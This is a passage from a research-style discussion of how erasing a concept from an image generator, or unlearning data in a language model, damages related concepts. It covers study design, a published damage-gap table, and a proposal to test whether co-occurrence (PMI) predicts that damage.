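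These intervals assume that all the images are independent. If the developer used 20 prompts with 20 images each, images from the same prompt would tend to succeed or fail together. A correlation of 0.1 between them would multiply the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the interval for the 12-point effect would then barely include zero. Writing 400 different prompts and generating one image for each avoids this problem. Using the same prompts and starting noise for the original and edited models, as Wang and colleagues do, also helps because it lets the developer compare the images pair by pair.

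An evaluation should report the partner's score along with the number of images that also show the target. It should also report a separate score for prompts that name both concepts. In this example, saucers score 62% on those prompts and 70% on prompts that name only a saucer.

### Equal erasure in published tests

Published results show how much it matters to compare methods at equal strength. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using about 200 images for each combination of target and prompt type. Four removed at least 99.4% of the target on prompts that named it. The table gives the average scores of these four methods over five targets, on a scale where the original model scores 100.

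| Method | Neighbours of the target | Unrelated concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPE | 71.9 | 99.6 | 27.7 |
| SLD | 58.8 | 89.2 | 30.3 |
| RECE | 56.1 | 93.5 | 37.4 |
| STEREO | 18.0 | 70.8 | 52.8 |

The difference, which the researchers call the damage gap, separates harm to neighbours from a general decline in the model. STEREO, for instance, also damaged unrelated concepts considerably. But the gap doesn't show whether neighbours are harmed because they usually appear with the target or because they look like it, since the unrelated concepts (such as a jellyfish or a melon) look nothing like the target. Distinguishing these two causes requires controls like the flowerpot.

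Wybitul and colleagues made a finer comparison in language models. They ran each unlearning method with four to six settings and five random seeds, which gave a curve of damage against forgetting for each model. They then read off the damage at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. An image test could do the same by running several erasure strengths and reading off the partner's score at the point where the target still appears in 5% of images.

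### Damage and measured co-occurrence

No published study appears to have compared damage to the partner with how often the two concepts appear together in the training data, though researchers have compared it with several other quantities.

Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring this damage in image generators. They searched LAION captions for words that accompany each target, such as "jockey" for a horse, but used these words to test for leakage. Their prompts described a scene without naming the horse, and they scored whether a horse appeared, but not whether the jockey still appeared. To measure damage, they tested neighbours such as ponies and donkeys, chosen by how much the model's internal activity for them overlapped with its activity for the target. When they added five more targets, including a snake, a tree and a car, the neighbours' average score fell steadily as this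 overlap increased, but only from 65.0 to 58.8.

*UPCORE* (2025) found that the more the internal vectors of the questions in the forget set differed from one another, the less useful the language model was after forgetting them. The damage did not correlate strongly with gradient similarity or the model's confidence. Su and colleagues found that comparisons between the forgotten texts and the other texts predict damage better than the properties of either set alone. The two results are compatible because *UPCORE* predicts the average damage from a whole forget set, while Su and colleagues predict the damage to one particular set of other texts.

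Closing this gap would require many pairs, because each pair supplies only one value of PMI, however many images the researchers generate for it. With ten pairs, as in EraseBench, a correlation between PMI and damage has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 pairs, and more if the analysis also controls for similarity and starting scores.

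A rough first test would still take little work. Amara and colleagues have already measured the damage for their ten pairs, and Qu and Xie have released their code, so someone could compute each pair's PMI without erasing any more concepts. The PMI values would be approximate, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on a different selection of LAION's captions than the one Qu and Xie counted.
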